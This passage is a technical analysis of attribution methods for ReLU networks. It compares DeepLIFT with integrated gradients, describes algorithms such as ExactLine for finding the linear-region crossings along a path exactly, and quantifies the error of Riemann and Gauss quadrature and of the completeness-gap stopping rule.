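The multiplier of 0.6 is a share of a different path. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepLIFT as IG applied one layer at a time, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) contains a similar theorem. For h₃, the path is a straight line from the first layer's outputs at the baseline, (0, 0), to its outputs at x, (3, 1), and h₃ is on for the last 0.6 of that line. The first layer's actual outputs follow a bent route,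 from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (3, 1).

The unit h₃ is active for 0.375/0.75 = 0.5 of the stretch where h₁ is active, and for 0.375/0.5 = 0.75 of the stretch where h₂ is active. IG in effect uses a separate fraction for each chain, while DeepLIFT uses 0.6 for both. The 0.6 is the average of the two fractions, weighted by how much each unit contributes to the rise in the input to h₃. Of the total rise of 5, h₁ contributes 3 and h₂ contributes 2, so the average is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.75)/5 = 0.6.

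This average gives the correct total change in h₃, which is why DeepLIFT satisfies completeness, but it divides that change differently between x₁ and x₂. Replacing 0.6 with the true share of h₃, 0.375, while still multiplying separate shares, would give (4.875, −0.75), which adds up to 4.125 instead of 3.

Each method's attributions add up to 3, so a completeness check cannot show which method a program used. Completeness is a single equation, so with n features it leaves n − 1 of the attributions free.

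The difference can be large enough to reverse the ranking of the features. On the path from (0, 2.5) to (3.5, 0) in the same network, h₃ is on only for the first fifth and the last seventh. Because it is on at both ends, DeepLIFT gives it a multiplier of 1, as if it were on throughout. IG gives (4.5, 1), which ranks x₁ first, while DeepLIFT gives (2.5, 3), which ranks x₂ first. Both add up to 5.5, the change in output.

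Here h₃ is on for 1/5 of the stretch where h₁ is on and 1/3 of the stretch where h₂ is on, so a multiplier of 1 is far from both. This happens because the change in h₁ raises the input to h₃ by 2.5 while the change in h₂ lowers it by 3, and the two partly cancel. One of the weights in the average is therefore negative, so the average can fall outside the range of the numbers it combines.

### When the two methods agree

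The chain formula implies that DeepLIFT and IG agree if no chain with non-zero weights contains two units that switch along the path. If a unit switches, the units that feed it do not, so its input is linear in t and its multiplier equals the share of the path on which it is active. The other units on the chain have multipliers of 0 or 1, so the product of the multipliers equals the chain's joint activity.

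A pair of networks from Sundararajan and colleagues illustrates the condition:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The two networks compute the same function, because their inner expressions differ only for x₁ < 1, where both outputs are zero. On the path from (0, 0) to (3, 1), IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. In f, only the outer unit switches along the path, and DeepLIFT also gives (1.5, −0.5). In g, the unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) switches as well, and DeepLIFT gives (2, −1). DeepLIFT therefore lacks implementation invariance, although Sarpong and Commey list its rescale rule as having it. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that the chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for the finite differences that DeepLIFT uses.

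The condition also holds in networks without biases if the baseline is zero, so DeepLIFT, like IG, equals gradient times input in that case. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove this for IG in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. They also trained three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and a ResNet-50 variant, with and without biases. Removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy, the rate at which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring ones, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

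Hesse and colleagues also measured the average relative difference between gradient times input and a sampled approximation of IG. It was 79% to 98% for the networks with biases and at most 1.2% for those without, where the difference came from sampling. In the ordinary classifiers, which have biases, units switching on or off between the zero baseline and the image therefore have a large effect on the attributions, and DeepLIFT is not guaranteed to match IG.

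Sarpong and Commey state that the two methods coincide in the limit of small input changes if the network has no skip connections, concatenation or attention. They credit this to Ancona and colleagues, who report an approximation tested by experiment. The limit holds for ReLU networks because no unit switches after the start of a small enough step from the baseline. Skip connections and concatenation don't affect this argument, because both are linear. But the limit is weak evidence about a typical explanation, in which the baseline is a black image far from the input.

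### Comparisons on trained networks

Ancona and colleagues compared the methods on classifiers of handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of n features, replaced the features in each set with zero, and measured the correlation between the change in output and the sum of those features' attributions. They repeated this for different values of n, up to about 80% of the features, and averaged over a thousand inputs per dataset. DeepLIFT and IG behaved very similarly in most cases, especially on simple models, and they recommend DeepLIFT as a faster approximation of IG. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) cites this and earlier evidence for the "remarkably similar behavior" of the two methods.

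This test is not very sensitive to the difference in the example network, because summing attributions over a large set of features hides any credit that moves between features in it. The results support using DeepLIFT as an approximation on models like those tested, but they do not bound its error for a single feature.

The clearest exception was an LSTM, a recurrent network that multiplies some of its internal values by others. DeepLIFT in this form loses completeness when a network contains such products. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂), whose output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at (2, 1). If the backward pass uses the ordinary derivative for the product, DeepLIFT gives 1 to each feature, so the attributions add up to 2 instead of 1, and a completeness check reveals the error in this case.

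## Finding the crossings exactly

In a deep network, the values at the two ends of the path do not determine how long each unit is on, so computing IG exactly requires finding the crossings in between. Sotoudeh and Thakur published an algorithm for this called ExactLine. It takes a piecewise-linear network and two endpoints, and returns an ordered list of points that divide the segment between the endpoints.

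### ExactLine, layer by layer

ExactLine sends the whole segment through the network one layer at a time. It keeps a list of points on the segment, and for each point it stores the fraction t and the output vector of the layers applied so far. The list starts with only the baseline (t = 0) and the input x (t = 1).

An affine layer maps a straight segment to a straight segment, so it adds no points. The program just applies the layer to the stored vectors.

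A ReLU layer can add points. Take one piece, on which the vector entering the layer moves in a straight line from q to r. Its i-th entry changes linearly from qᵢ to rᵢ, so it changes sign at most once, at the fraction

−qᵢ / (rᵢ − qᵢ)

of the piece. If this fraction lies between 0 and 1, the program adds a point there. The formula divides by zero when qᵢ = rᵢ, so it is safer to check first that the two values have opposite signs.

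Once the program has added these points, no entry changes sign inside a piece, so ReLU is linear on each piece and the layer's output moves in a straight line there. The program can then process each piece in the same way for the next layer. After the last layer, every unit keeps its state throughout each piece, so one gradient computation at the piece's midpoint is enough.

On the example network, with the path from (0, 0) to (4, 2), the inputs to h₁ and h₂ go from (−1, −1) to (3, 1). The formula gives 1/4 for h₁ and 1/2 for h₂, so the list grows to four points:

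| t | Inputs to h₁ and h₂ | h₁ and h₂ | Input to h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −2 |
| 1/4 | 0, −1/2 | 0, 0 | −2 |
| 1/2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3 |

The input to h₃ changes sign only on the last piece, where it goes from −1 to 3. By the formula, the crossing is a quarter of the way along this piece, at t = 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. The output also uses h₁ directly, so the program must carry h₁ past the second layer as an extra entry. One gradient from each of the four pieces then gives IG = (4.5, −1.5), as before.

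On the first piece, the outputs of the first layer stay at (0, 0) while the input moves, so a program that used those outputs to compute a point's position on the path would divide by zero. Storing t with every point avoids this.

### Max-pooling

At a max-pooling layer, a crossing is a point where a different entry of a window becomes the largest. Each entry again moves linearly from qᵢ to rᵢ along a piece. If entry m is currently the largest, entry i catches up with it at the fraction

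(qᵢ − qₘ) / ((rₘ − qₘ) − (rᵢ − qᵢ)).

The program finds the smallest such fraction that is still ahead, adds a point there, makes that entry the new leader and repeats. It stops when the leader is the entry that is largest at the end of the piece.

For example, suppose a window has three entries. The first stays at 2, the second rises from 0 to 3, and the third rises from −2 to 6. The second reaches the first at 2/3 and the third reaches it earlier, at 1/2, so the program adds a point at 1/2. The third entry is also the largest at the end, so the search stops there. The second entry passes the first at 2/3, but the output does not change because the third is larger than both by then.

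If two entries tie for the lead, the program should choose the one that rises faster. Suppose one entry stays at 1, a second rises from 1 to 3, and a third rises from 0 to 4. The third takes the lead at 1/2, when it passes the second. A program that picked the first entry as the leader would put the crossing at 1/4 and miss the real one. Sotoudeh and Thakur's pseudocode does not break ties by speed. This could matter with a black baseline, because a convolution gives the same value wherever its input is all black.

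With s entries in a window, the leader can change at most s − 1 times, and after each change the program compares the new leader with all the other entries, so the work per window grows with s². If a ReLU comes directly before or after the pooling, the program can ignore any change of leader that happens while all the entries are negative, because the output is zero before and after the change. Sotoudeh and Thakur give a version for ReLU and pooling combined that skips these points.

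### Stepping from region to region

In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) follow the path one region at a time. At the current point, a forward pass gives each unit's input z. The program also passes the displacement d through the same layers, without the biases and with every unit held in its current state, to get the rate r at which each input changes with t. A unit's input would reach zero after t increases by −z/r, so the smallest positive value of −z/r over all units in all layers gives the next crossing. The program moves just past that crossing and repeats the calculation.

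In the example network, the predictions are as follows:

| Position t | h₁ switches at | h₂ switches at | h₃ switches at | Next crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | never | 1/4 |
| just after 1/4 | never | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| just after 1/2 | never | never | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| just after 5/8 | never | never | never | none |

The prediction for h₃ changes twice, because its input rises faster as h₁ and then h₂ switch on. Only the nearest predicted crossing is reliable, since each prediction assumes that no other unit switches first. The program can stop as soon as the activation pattern matches the one at x. Regions are convex, so the rest of the path stays in the region containing x.

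This method needs little memory because it stores only one point at a time. But it has to find the crossings one after another, whereas ExactLine can work on all the pieces at a layer in parallel.

Rounding errors could leave the program stuck at a boundary, so Gamba and colleagues always take a step of at least τ, a small fixed length. A step of that size can skip a region. With τ = 10⁻⁶ and double-precision arithmetic, 2% of the regions they found were no larger than τ. The effect on IG is small, because missing a region that fills a share w of the path changes the average gradient by w times the difference between that region's gradient and the one used in its place.

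Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, find the next crossing by passing intervals forward through the network. Each layer computes the range of positions on the line where its current linear form holds, and intersects that range with the one from the earlier layers. After the last layer, the upper end of the range is the next crossing. Miwa and colleagues built this into layers for the Keras library, so users do not have to derive the conditions for each new architecture.

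They wanted it for a statistical test of whether the part of a brain scan highlighted by a saliency map really differs from the same part of a reference scan. The test requires knowing where along a line of altered images the map would still highlight the same part. A program for IG could use the same intervals and compute one gradient in each.

### Earlier uses of the same idea

A NeurIPS reviewer of Sotoudeh and Thakur's paper called ExactLine a repeated application of the most straightforward method, and found it hard to believe that nobody had used something similar. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) did use a similar method in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, though not to compute attributions. They count the regions along a line exactly by adding one layer at a time and working out how it splits the existing pieces.

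Economists computed attributions this way much earlier. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, divide the cost of deliveries among the destinations. The cost F(x) of the cheapest plan that meets demands x from depots with limited stock is piecewise linear in x. Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, each destination's price per unit is its average marginal cost, so price times demand is the IG attribution with a zero baseline.

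Samet and colleagues compute the prices with the same finite sum over pieces. They find the breakpoints by parametric programming, which follows the cheapest plan as the demands grow and records where the plan has to change. This is similar to stepping from one linear region of a ReLU network to the next.

In their example, two depots hold 20 units each and two destinations need 20 units each. These are the costs per unit:

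| | To destination 1 | To destination 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From depot 1 | 10 | 15 |
| From depot 2 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

For the first half of the path, depot 1 can supply everything, and the marginal costs are 10 for destination 1 and 15 for destination 2. After that, an extra unit for destination 1 has to come from depot 2 and costs 1,000. An extra unit for destination 2 costs 1,005, because the cheapest option is to send it from depot 1 for 15 and replace one of destination 1's units, which cost 10, with one from depot 2 for 1,000. Averaging over the two halves gives unit prices of 505 and 510, which add up to the full cost of 20,300 for delivering 20 units to each destination. If each destination paid for its own deliveries under the cheapest plan, destination 1 would pay 20,000 and destination 2 only 300.

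Samet and colleagues prove that in such problems a path from zero demand meets only finitely many kinks. They also show that this can fail for other linear programs. Their example is max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give for IG. Kaleta and Toczyłowski later extended exact computation to a wider class of linear programs, and note that earlier work had usually sampled the path.

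### Bisection

Convexity also allows a simpler search that uses only the activation patterns. The program compares the patterns at the two ends of an interval. If they are the same, both ends lie in one region, so there is no crossing between them and the program stops searching that interval. If they differ, the program splits the interval in the middle and tests both halves. In the example network, all three units are on at t = 3/4 and at t = 1, so the program doesn't search further between these points.

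The program has to compare the states of all the units, because a deep unit such as h₃ can be on at both ends of an interval and off in between. Comparing gradients can also fail because the set of inputs with a given gradient is not always convex.

Plain bisection only approximates most crossings. It takes about 25,000 forward passes to locate about 2,600 evenly spread crossings to within a millionth of the path, while stepping from one crossing to the next takes about 2,600 steps.

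Bisection becomes exact if the program splits intervals at computed crossings instead of in the middle. When the patterns at the two ends of an interval differ, the program finds the first layer where they differ. All earlier layers have the same pattern at both ends and, by convexity, throughout the interval. The inputs to the differing layer are therefore linear in t, so ExactLine's formula gives that layer's crossings exactly, and the program can split the interval there.

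Comparing patterns is also a way to check a list of crossings from another method. If the patterns just inside the two ends of a piece are the same, the list isn't missing any crossings in that piece.

### Why the kinks of the output are not enough

It might seem simpler to ignore the hidden units and look for the points where the output bends along the path. Between two bends, the output is a straight line in t, so a single gradient might seem to be enough. The function

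f = ReLU(10x₁ − 9x₂ − 0.5) − ReLU(−9x₁ + 10x₂ − 0.5)

shows how this can fail. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal t, so the input to each unit is t − 0.5. Both units switch on at t = 1/2, and their outputs cancel from then on, so f is 0 along the whole path and never bends.

The gradient changes from (0, 0) on the first half of the path to (10, −9) − (−9, 10) = (19, −19) on the second half. Its average is (9.5, −9.5), which is also IG because the displacement is (1, 1).

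A program that looked only for bends would treat the path as one piece and take one gradient. A gradient from the first half would give attributions of (0, 0), and one from the second half would give (19, −19). At the midpoint, both units have an input of zero, so the result would depend on the derivative the software uses for ReLU at zero. Each pair of attributions sums to 0, so a completeness check would accept any of them.

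The correct answer changes little when the input moves slightly and the cancellation is no longer exact. At (1, 1.01), the units switch on at about t = 0.55 and t = 0.45, the output bends at both points, and IG is about (9.41, −9.60). The result from a program that looked for bends would therefore jump from (0, 0) or (19, −19) to values close to (9.5, −9.5) after this tiny change in the input.

This failure requires at least two units to switch at the same point. If only one unit switches, the gradient jump is a multiple of its boundary's normal, and the direction of a path that passes through the boundary has a component along that normal. The output's slope along the path therefore stays the same only if the gradient jump is zero, in which case the program can safely ignore the crossing.

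ExactLine avoids the problem because it splits the path wherever a hidden unit's input changes sign. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that their definition of a valid list is weaker, requiring only that the output be affine along each piece. They also describe how to shorten a list by deleting points that are unnecessary under this definition. For the function above, that would delete the point at t = 1/2, so a program that computes IG should skip this step.

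### How many crossings to expect

On each piece, the input to a ReLU unit changes sign at most once. A layer of d units therefore cuts a piece into at most d + 1 smaller ones, and l layers produce at most (d + 1)ˡ pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur state this bound as O(dˡ). For three layers of 100 units, the bound is about a million, far below the 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns that 300 units could have in principle. The bound still grows exponentially with depth, and some networks come close to it. The zigzag network that Huchette and colleagues describe has 4ᴸ pieces, and its bound is 5ᴸ.

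Typical networks have far fewer regions along a segment. Hanin and Rolnick's result for random networks with a single input also applies to a segment in a larger input space, where the average number of regions is roughly proportional to the segment's length times the number of units. Depth affects this average only by adding units.

They explain this by considering one unit at a time. A unit switches where the weighted sum of its inputs cancels its bias. If this sum changes at a moderate rate along the line, it cannot rise and fall across most of its range many times. If the bias is also spread over many possible values, the sum is likely to cancel it at only a few points. Each unit then adds a roughly constant number of crossings, regardless of its layer.

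The result therefore assumes that the gradients of the units' inputs are not too large on average and that the biases do not cluster around one value. Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, write the first condition as a bound on the expected size of the gradient and note that a common way of initializing ReLU networks satisfies it. Training could break either condition, and Hanin and Rolnick do not prove that it never does.

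They tested this on fully connected networks with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits. In each of six runs, they counted the regions along 100 lines, each passing through the origin and a random training image. If black pixels have the value 0, the IG path from a black baseline is part of such a line. Before training, the number of regions was close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training and then rose, but stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 epochs. Qi and Wei found similar results for small networks trained on two-dimensional data.

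Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the pieces for three convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs:

| Network | Average number of pieces |
|---|---|
| convsmall | 2,583 |
| convmedium | 3,579 |
| convbig | 14,065 |

The averages exclude images for which a sampled approximation needed more than 1,000 points, so they may not represent the hardest cases. Sotoudeh and Thakur also report that, in practice, most ReLU units do not switch along the segment.

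The number of pieces also depends on the direction of the path and on how the network was trained. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared random changes to an image with changes of the same size made by the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient to fool the classifier. Lines in the fast gradient sign direction usually crossed more regions than lines in random directions. Networks trained to resist such attacks had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input, so exact IG would take less computation for them.

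A line can cross many regions while the output along it bends little. Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet-18 image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels wrong. For each network, they counted the regions along lines between training images and measured how far the output strays from a straight line between its values at the two ends. The number of regions kept growing with width, but beyond a certain width the output became straighter. They suggest that neighbouring regions in large networks can have nearly the same affine map. If so, many crossings would have little effect on IG. But a straight output does not prove this, because the two-unit function above has a perfectly straight output and a large change in gradient.

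Armenta's lower bound on the number of switches is the number of units whose state differs between the baseline and x, so two forward passes are enough to compute it for a particular input. The total number of switches is at least this large and has the same parity, because a unit switches an odd number of times if it ends in a different state and an even number of times otherwise.

Max-pooling windows also count towards the bound if different entries are largest at the two ends. They do not follow the odd-even rule, because in a window with three entries the largest can change from the first to the second and then to the third, which is two switches. The bound is on the number of switches, which can be larger than the number of crossings. In the two-unit function, for example, two units switch at a single crossing.

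The odd-even rule gives a quick test for a program that finds crossings in a network without max-pooling. If 800 units differ between the ends and the program reports 1,203 switches, its count is wrong. An even total could still be wrong, since the program may have missed both switches of a unit that turns on and then off again.

### Time, memory and rounding

Sotoudeh and Thakur ran ExactLine on ordinary processors, using 16 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. It often took only seconds, even for networks with more than 60,000 units. Computing the gradients took longer, so some experiments lasted several minutes. For many smaller networks, the whole IG computation took at most a few seconds, and Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the exact method for these. For the largest of the three CIFAR-10 networks, the exact method requires about 14,000 gradients per image, while people usually take a few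 hundred samples at most.

ExactLine took more than an hour on large image classifiers of the kind trained on ImageNet, which Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute to very large max-pooling layers. It also often needed hundreds of gigabytes of memory, because it stores a layer's output at every point on the list. For example, a layer with 800,000 outputs takes up 32 gigabytes at 10,000 points if each number occupies four bytes. To limit memory use, their program cuts the segment into parts and processes them in turn. This does not change the attributions, since IG is a sum over pieces. They suggest using graphics processors to speed up the search, but did not use them in their experiments.

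Floating-point arithmetic adds a small error because the computed crossings are slightly out of place. By the jump formula, moving a crossing by ε changes the attribution of feature i by ε times dᵢ times the jump in the i-th partial derivative. In the example network, an error of 10⁻⁶ in h₃'s crossing position changes the attribution of x₂ by 4 × 10⁻⁶. Rounding can also reverse the order of two crossings that almost coincide, but the piece between them is so short that its gradient has almost no weight.

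## The error of sampling the gradient at a finite number of points

Exact IG requires one gradient per piece, or about 14,000 per image for the largest of Sotoudeh and Thakur's three CIFAR-10 networks. A Riemann sum uses only as many gradients as the user chooses, but its error depends on the size of the gradient jumps and where they fall between the sample points.

### One error term per crossing

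A left Riemann sum divides the path into n cells of equal length, computes the gradient at the start of each cell and uses it for the whole cell. Suppose that crossing k is at fraction tₖ and that the next sample point is at sₖ. (In the last cell there is no next sample, and sₖ = 1.) Between tₖ and sₖ, the true gradient includes the jump Jₖ but the sampled gradient does not. After sₖ, both include it. The crossing therefore changes the average gradient by −(sₖ − tₖ)Jₖ, and

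sampled IGᵢ − exact IGᵢ = −dᵢ × Σₖ (sₖ − tₖ) Jₖᵢ.

This formula is exact even if many crossings fall in the same cell. The gradient at any point on the path is the gradient at the baseline plus all the jumps before that point, so the total error is the sum of the errors from each jump.

On the example network, with the path from (0, 0) to (4, 2), five left samples fall at t = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8:

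| Crossing | Jump | Next sample | Distance | Error in x₁ | Error in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | (2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.15 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | (0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5/8 | (−1, −2) | 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | | | | −0.5 | 0.7 |

The sampled attributions are (4, −0.8) instead of (4.5, −1.5). They add up to 3.2 instead of 3, a completeness gap of 7%, but the attribution of x₂ is off by 47%.

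### Left, right, midpoint and trapezoid sums

Let Vᵢ be the sum of the absolute jumps in the i-th partial derivative, |J₁ᵢ| + |J₂ᵢ| + …. Each jump is at most 1/n from the next sample, so the error of a left sum is at most |dᵢ|Vᵢ/n. A right sum uses the gradient at the end of each cell, so it includes each jump too early instead of too late. The error from each jump therefore has the opposite sign, and the total error has the same bound.

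The midpoint rule uses the gradient at the centre of each cell. If a jump falls in the first half of a cell, the rule applies it to the whole cell, including the part before the jump. If the jump falls in the second half, the rule omits it from the part of the cell after the jump. The part with the error is at most half a cell long in either case, so the total error is at most |dᵢ|Vᵢ/(2n).

The trapezoid rule averages the gradients at the two ends of each cell, which takes n + 1 gradients. It applies half of each jump to the whole cell. The error is therefore the jump times the distance from the crossing to the centre of the cell, so the bound is the same as for the midpoint rule.

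In the example, V₁ = 3 and V₂ = 2. The bounds guarantee an error below 5% for x₂ with at least 54 left samples or 27 midpoint samples. The exact sum needs four gradients once the crossings are known.

These are the results of several rules with five cells or, for Gauss–Legendre, five points:

| Rule | Gradients | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 4 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| Right | 5 | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
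| Midpoint | 5 | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| Trapezoid | 6 | 4.4 | −1.2 | 3.2 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 5 | 3.71 | −1.43 | 2.28 |
| Exact | 4 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

The first four rules have the same completeness gap, although their errors for x₂ range from 7% to 47%. Gauss–Legendre has by far the largest gap, 24%, but gives the most accurate value for x₂.

### Why Simpson and Gauss rules lose their advantage

For smooth integrands, some rules converge much faster than 1/n. Simpson's rule fits a parabola through each group of three neighbouring samples, and its error falls as 1/n⁴. Gauss–Legendre quadrature chooses both the points and their weights so that n samples integrate every polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1 exactly. Both work well when the samples approximately determine the integrand between them. Samples of a step function don't, because a jump can be anywhere between two neighbouring samples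 without changing either value.

Any rule with fixed sample points has a limit on its guaranteed accuracy. Take n points on a path of length 1, with weights that add up to 1, as they must for the rule to be correct for a linear model. Suppose the gradient has a single jump of size J, at a crossing somewhere between two neighbouring sample points a distance L apart. As the crossing moves between them, the estimate stays the same while the exact average changes by up to JL, so the error is at least JL/2 for some position of the crossing. If the crossing is between an end of the path and the nearest sample, the error can be as large as J times the distance between them. To keep the error within eJ for every position of the crossing, the n − 1 gaps between samples can be at most 2e long and the two gaps at the ends at most e. The gaps add up to the length of the path, so 2ne ≥ 1 and e is at least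 1/(2n). The midpoint rule achieves this limit, so no such rule has a better guarantee for a single jump at an unknown position.

The worst-case error of Simpson's rule is a third larger than that of the trapezoid rule. Its weights inside the path alternate between 4/(3n) and 2/(3n), and a jump right next to one of the heavier samples causes an error of 2/(3n) times the size of the jump.

Gauss–Legendre points are close together near the ends of the path and about 1.6/n apart in the middle. A jump in the middle can therefore cause an error of roughly 0.8/n times the size of the jump, compared with 0.5/n for the midpoint rule. For jumps in about the first or last tenth of the path, Gauss–Legendre has the smaller worst-case error.

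*Asymptotic Error Analysis of Gauss Quadrature for Nonsmooth Functions* (Liu, 2025) derives the error for less smooth integrands. The error falls only as a power of n that depends on how smooth the integrand is. For a continuous function with a kink, it falls as 1/n². Liu's theorem requires a continuous integrand, so it does not cover the gradient of a ReLU network. For that gradient, the error falls no faster than 1/n, by the argument about a single crossing.

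### What the completeness gap measures

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended adding samples until the attributions add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′). This is still the usual stopping rule, and it has some theoretical support. Feng, Yang and colleagues prove in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) that the completeness gap of a Riemann sum equals the quadrature error of the summed integral. They conclude that the gap can serve as an empirical proxy for the numerical integration error.

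The proof uses the chain rule to show that the sampled attributions add up to a Riemann sum for the integral of the rate at which F changes along the path. That integral equals F(x) − F(x′). Feng and colleagues assume that F is continuously differentiable, but the same steps work for a ReLU network if the path passes through the boundaries between linear regions and no sample lies on a boundary.

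The theorem is about one integral, while IG consists of one integral per feature. For a left sum, the gap in terms of crossings is

sum of sampled attributions − (F(x) − F(x′)) = −Σₖ (sₖ − tₖ) (Jₖ · d).

Large errors from different crossings can cancel. In the example, the crossing at 1/4 contributes −1.2 and the one at 5/8 contributes 1.4, which leaves 0.2.

The errors can also cancel between features at the same crossing, because the dot product Jₖ · d can be small even when its terms are large. If a single unit with normal v switches at a crossing, the error in feature i is dᵢvᵢ/(v · d) times that crossing's contribution to the gap. For example, for ReLU(10x₁ − 9x₂ − 0.5) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), v · d = 10 − 9 = 1, so the error in x₁ is ten times the gap.

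In the extreme case of the function with two such units, whose outputs cancel along the whole path, five left samples give (7.6, −7.6) instead of (9.5, −9.5), yet the gap is zero. The stopping rule would even accept (0, 0), which a single sample at the baseline gives.

A large gap does imply a large total error. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, point out that the gap is a lower bound on the total error, by the triangle inequality. If the sum of the attributions is off by 10% of its correct value, the absolute errors of the individual features add up to at least 10% of that value.

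### How the stopping rule selects for cancellation

The stopping rule also favors numbers of samples at which the gap happens to be small. On the example network, the gap is 7% with five left samples, 11% with six and 14% with seven. With eight it is zero, if the software uses the common convention that ReLU has derivative 0 at 0. A user who adds one sample at a time until the gap is at most 5% would therefore stop at eight. The attributions are then (4, −1), and the attribution to x₂ is off by a third.

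With eight samples, three of the points lie exactly on crossings, but the problem does not depend on this. With thirteen samples, no point lies on a crossing, the gap is 2.6%, and the attribution to x₂ is still off by 18%.

A stricter rule could require the gap to stay small as the number of samples grows. That rule would reject eight samples, since nine give a gap of 11%, but it would still accept (7.6, −7.6) in the two-unit function.

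A better check is to shift all the sample points by the same random amount, between 0 and 1/n, and compare the attributions feature by feature. In the two-unit function, five samples give either (7.6, −7.6) or (11.4, −11.4), depending on the shift. Neither has a completeness gap, but the difference between them reveals the error. The average over all shifts is exactly IG, because every point of the path is equally likely to be sampled. The spread over a few shifts therefore estimates the error for each feature, and computing it takes only a few extra sums.

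Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, find that contributions cancel at a finer level, among the chains of units that lead to the output. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one unit was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the logit for 3, because large positive and negative contributions along its chains cancelled. The completeness gap is the sum of the sampling errors of all the chains, which can cancel, so a small gap does not bound the error of a single chain.

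### The errors that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured

Exact IG makes it possible to measure the sampling error in each feature's attribution on a trained network. Sotoudeh and Thakur did this in 2019 for the three CIFAR-10 networks. For each test image, they computed exact IG from a black baseline. They then found the number of samples at which the sampled attributions approximately added up to the change in output, and compared those attributions with the exact ones.

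In a second experiment, they increased the number of samples until the attributions were within 5% of exact IG. A particular number of samples, such as five, was sometimes accurate by luck while four and six were not, so they also required the error to stay within 5% for up to five more samples.

| Network | Mean error under the stopping rule | Samples for 5% error: left | Right | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
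| convsmall | 24.95% | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| convmedium | 24.05% | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| convbig | 45.34% | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The first column confirms that the stopping rule can fail badly on real networks. The attributions had roughly the right sum but were wrong by a quarter to almost half on average.

Like the region counts, the sample counts leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples, so the averages are too low for the whole test set. A user who relies on them will get a larger error on the images that need the most samples. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend first running the exact method on a test set to learn how many samples a given network needs.

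Their printed formula for the sampled sum is also odd. It runs from k = 0 to k = m and gives every term a weight of 1/m, so the m + 1 weights add up to 1 + 1/m. A left sum would stop at k = m − 1. On a linear model, the printed formula makes every attribution too large by a factor of 1 + 1/m, or 5% with m = 20.

The extra term equals the gradient at x times the displacement, divided by m. If the experiments used the formula as printed, this term would account for part of the measured error, mainly on images where the stopping rule accepted a small m. The paper's code repository, 95616ARG's *SyReNN*, includes a command that reruns the experiment, so the effect of removing the term would be easy to measure.

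According to the same repository, rounding errors matter most near the origin, where the inputs of most units are close to zero. The path from a black baseline starts there if black pixels have the value 0, but rounding errors are probably far too small to explain a difference of 25%.

No one seems to have directly replicated the 2019 measurements. Singhi and Kumari (2024) addressed a related question in *Strengthening Interpretability*, a reproducibility study of IDGI, which is a modification of IG. They varied the number of samples and examined the numerical stability of the resulting maps, but did not measure the distance from exact IG on these networks.

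### Why a few hundred samples can be enough

For convbig, a few hundred samples replace about 14,000 pieces, so a typical cell contains more than 50 crossings. This can still work because the error bound depends on the total size of the jumps, not on their number. Suppose a partial derivative rises from 0 to 1 in 10,000 small steps. Then Vᵢ = 1, as it would for a single jump, and 100 left samples give the average to within 0.01. If neighbouring regions of large networks have nearly the same affine map, as Gamba and colleagues suggest, many crossings change the gradient only slightly.

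Errors from different crossings can also cancel. For the midpoint and trapezoid rules, the sign of a jump's error depends on where in the cell the jump falls. If 10,000 jumps have the same size J and their positions within the cells are independent and uniformly distributed, the bound on the error of the average gradient is 5,000 J/n, but the typical error is only about 29 J/n.

A left sum benefits less from this, because the distance to the next sample is never negative. On average it is half a cell, so the jumps together cause a systematic error of about −1/(2n) times their sum. The sum of the jumps is just the gradient at x minus the gradient at the baseline. The trapezoid rule removes this part of the error exactly, since

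trapezoid sum = left sum + dᵢ × (gradient at x − gradient at x′)ᵢ / (2n).

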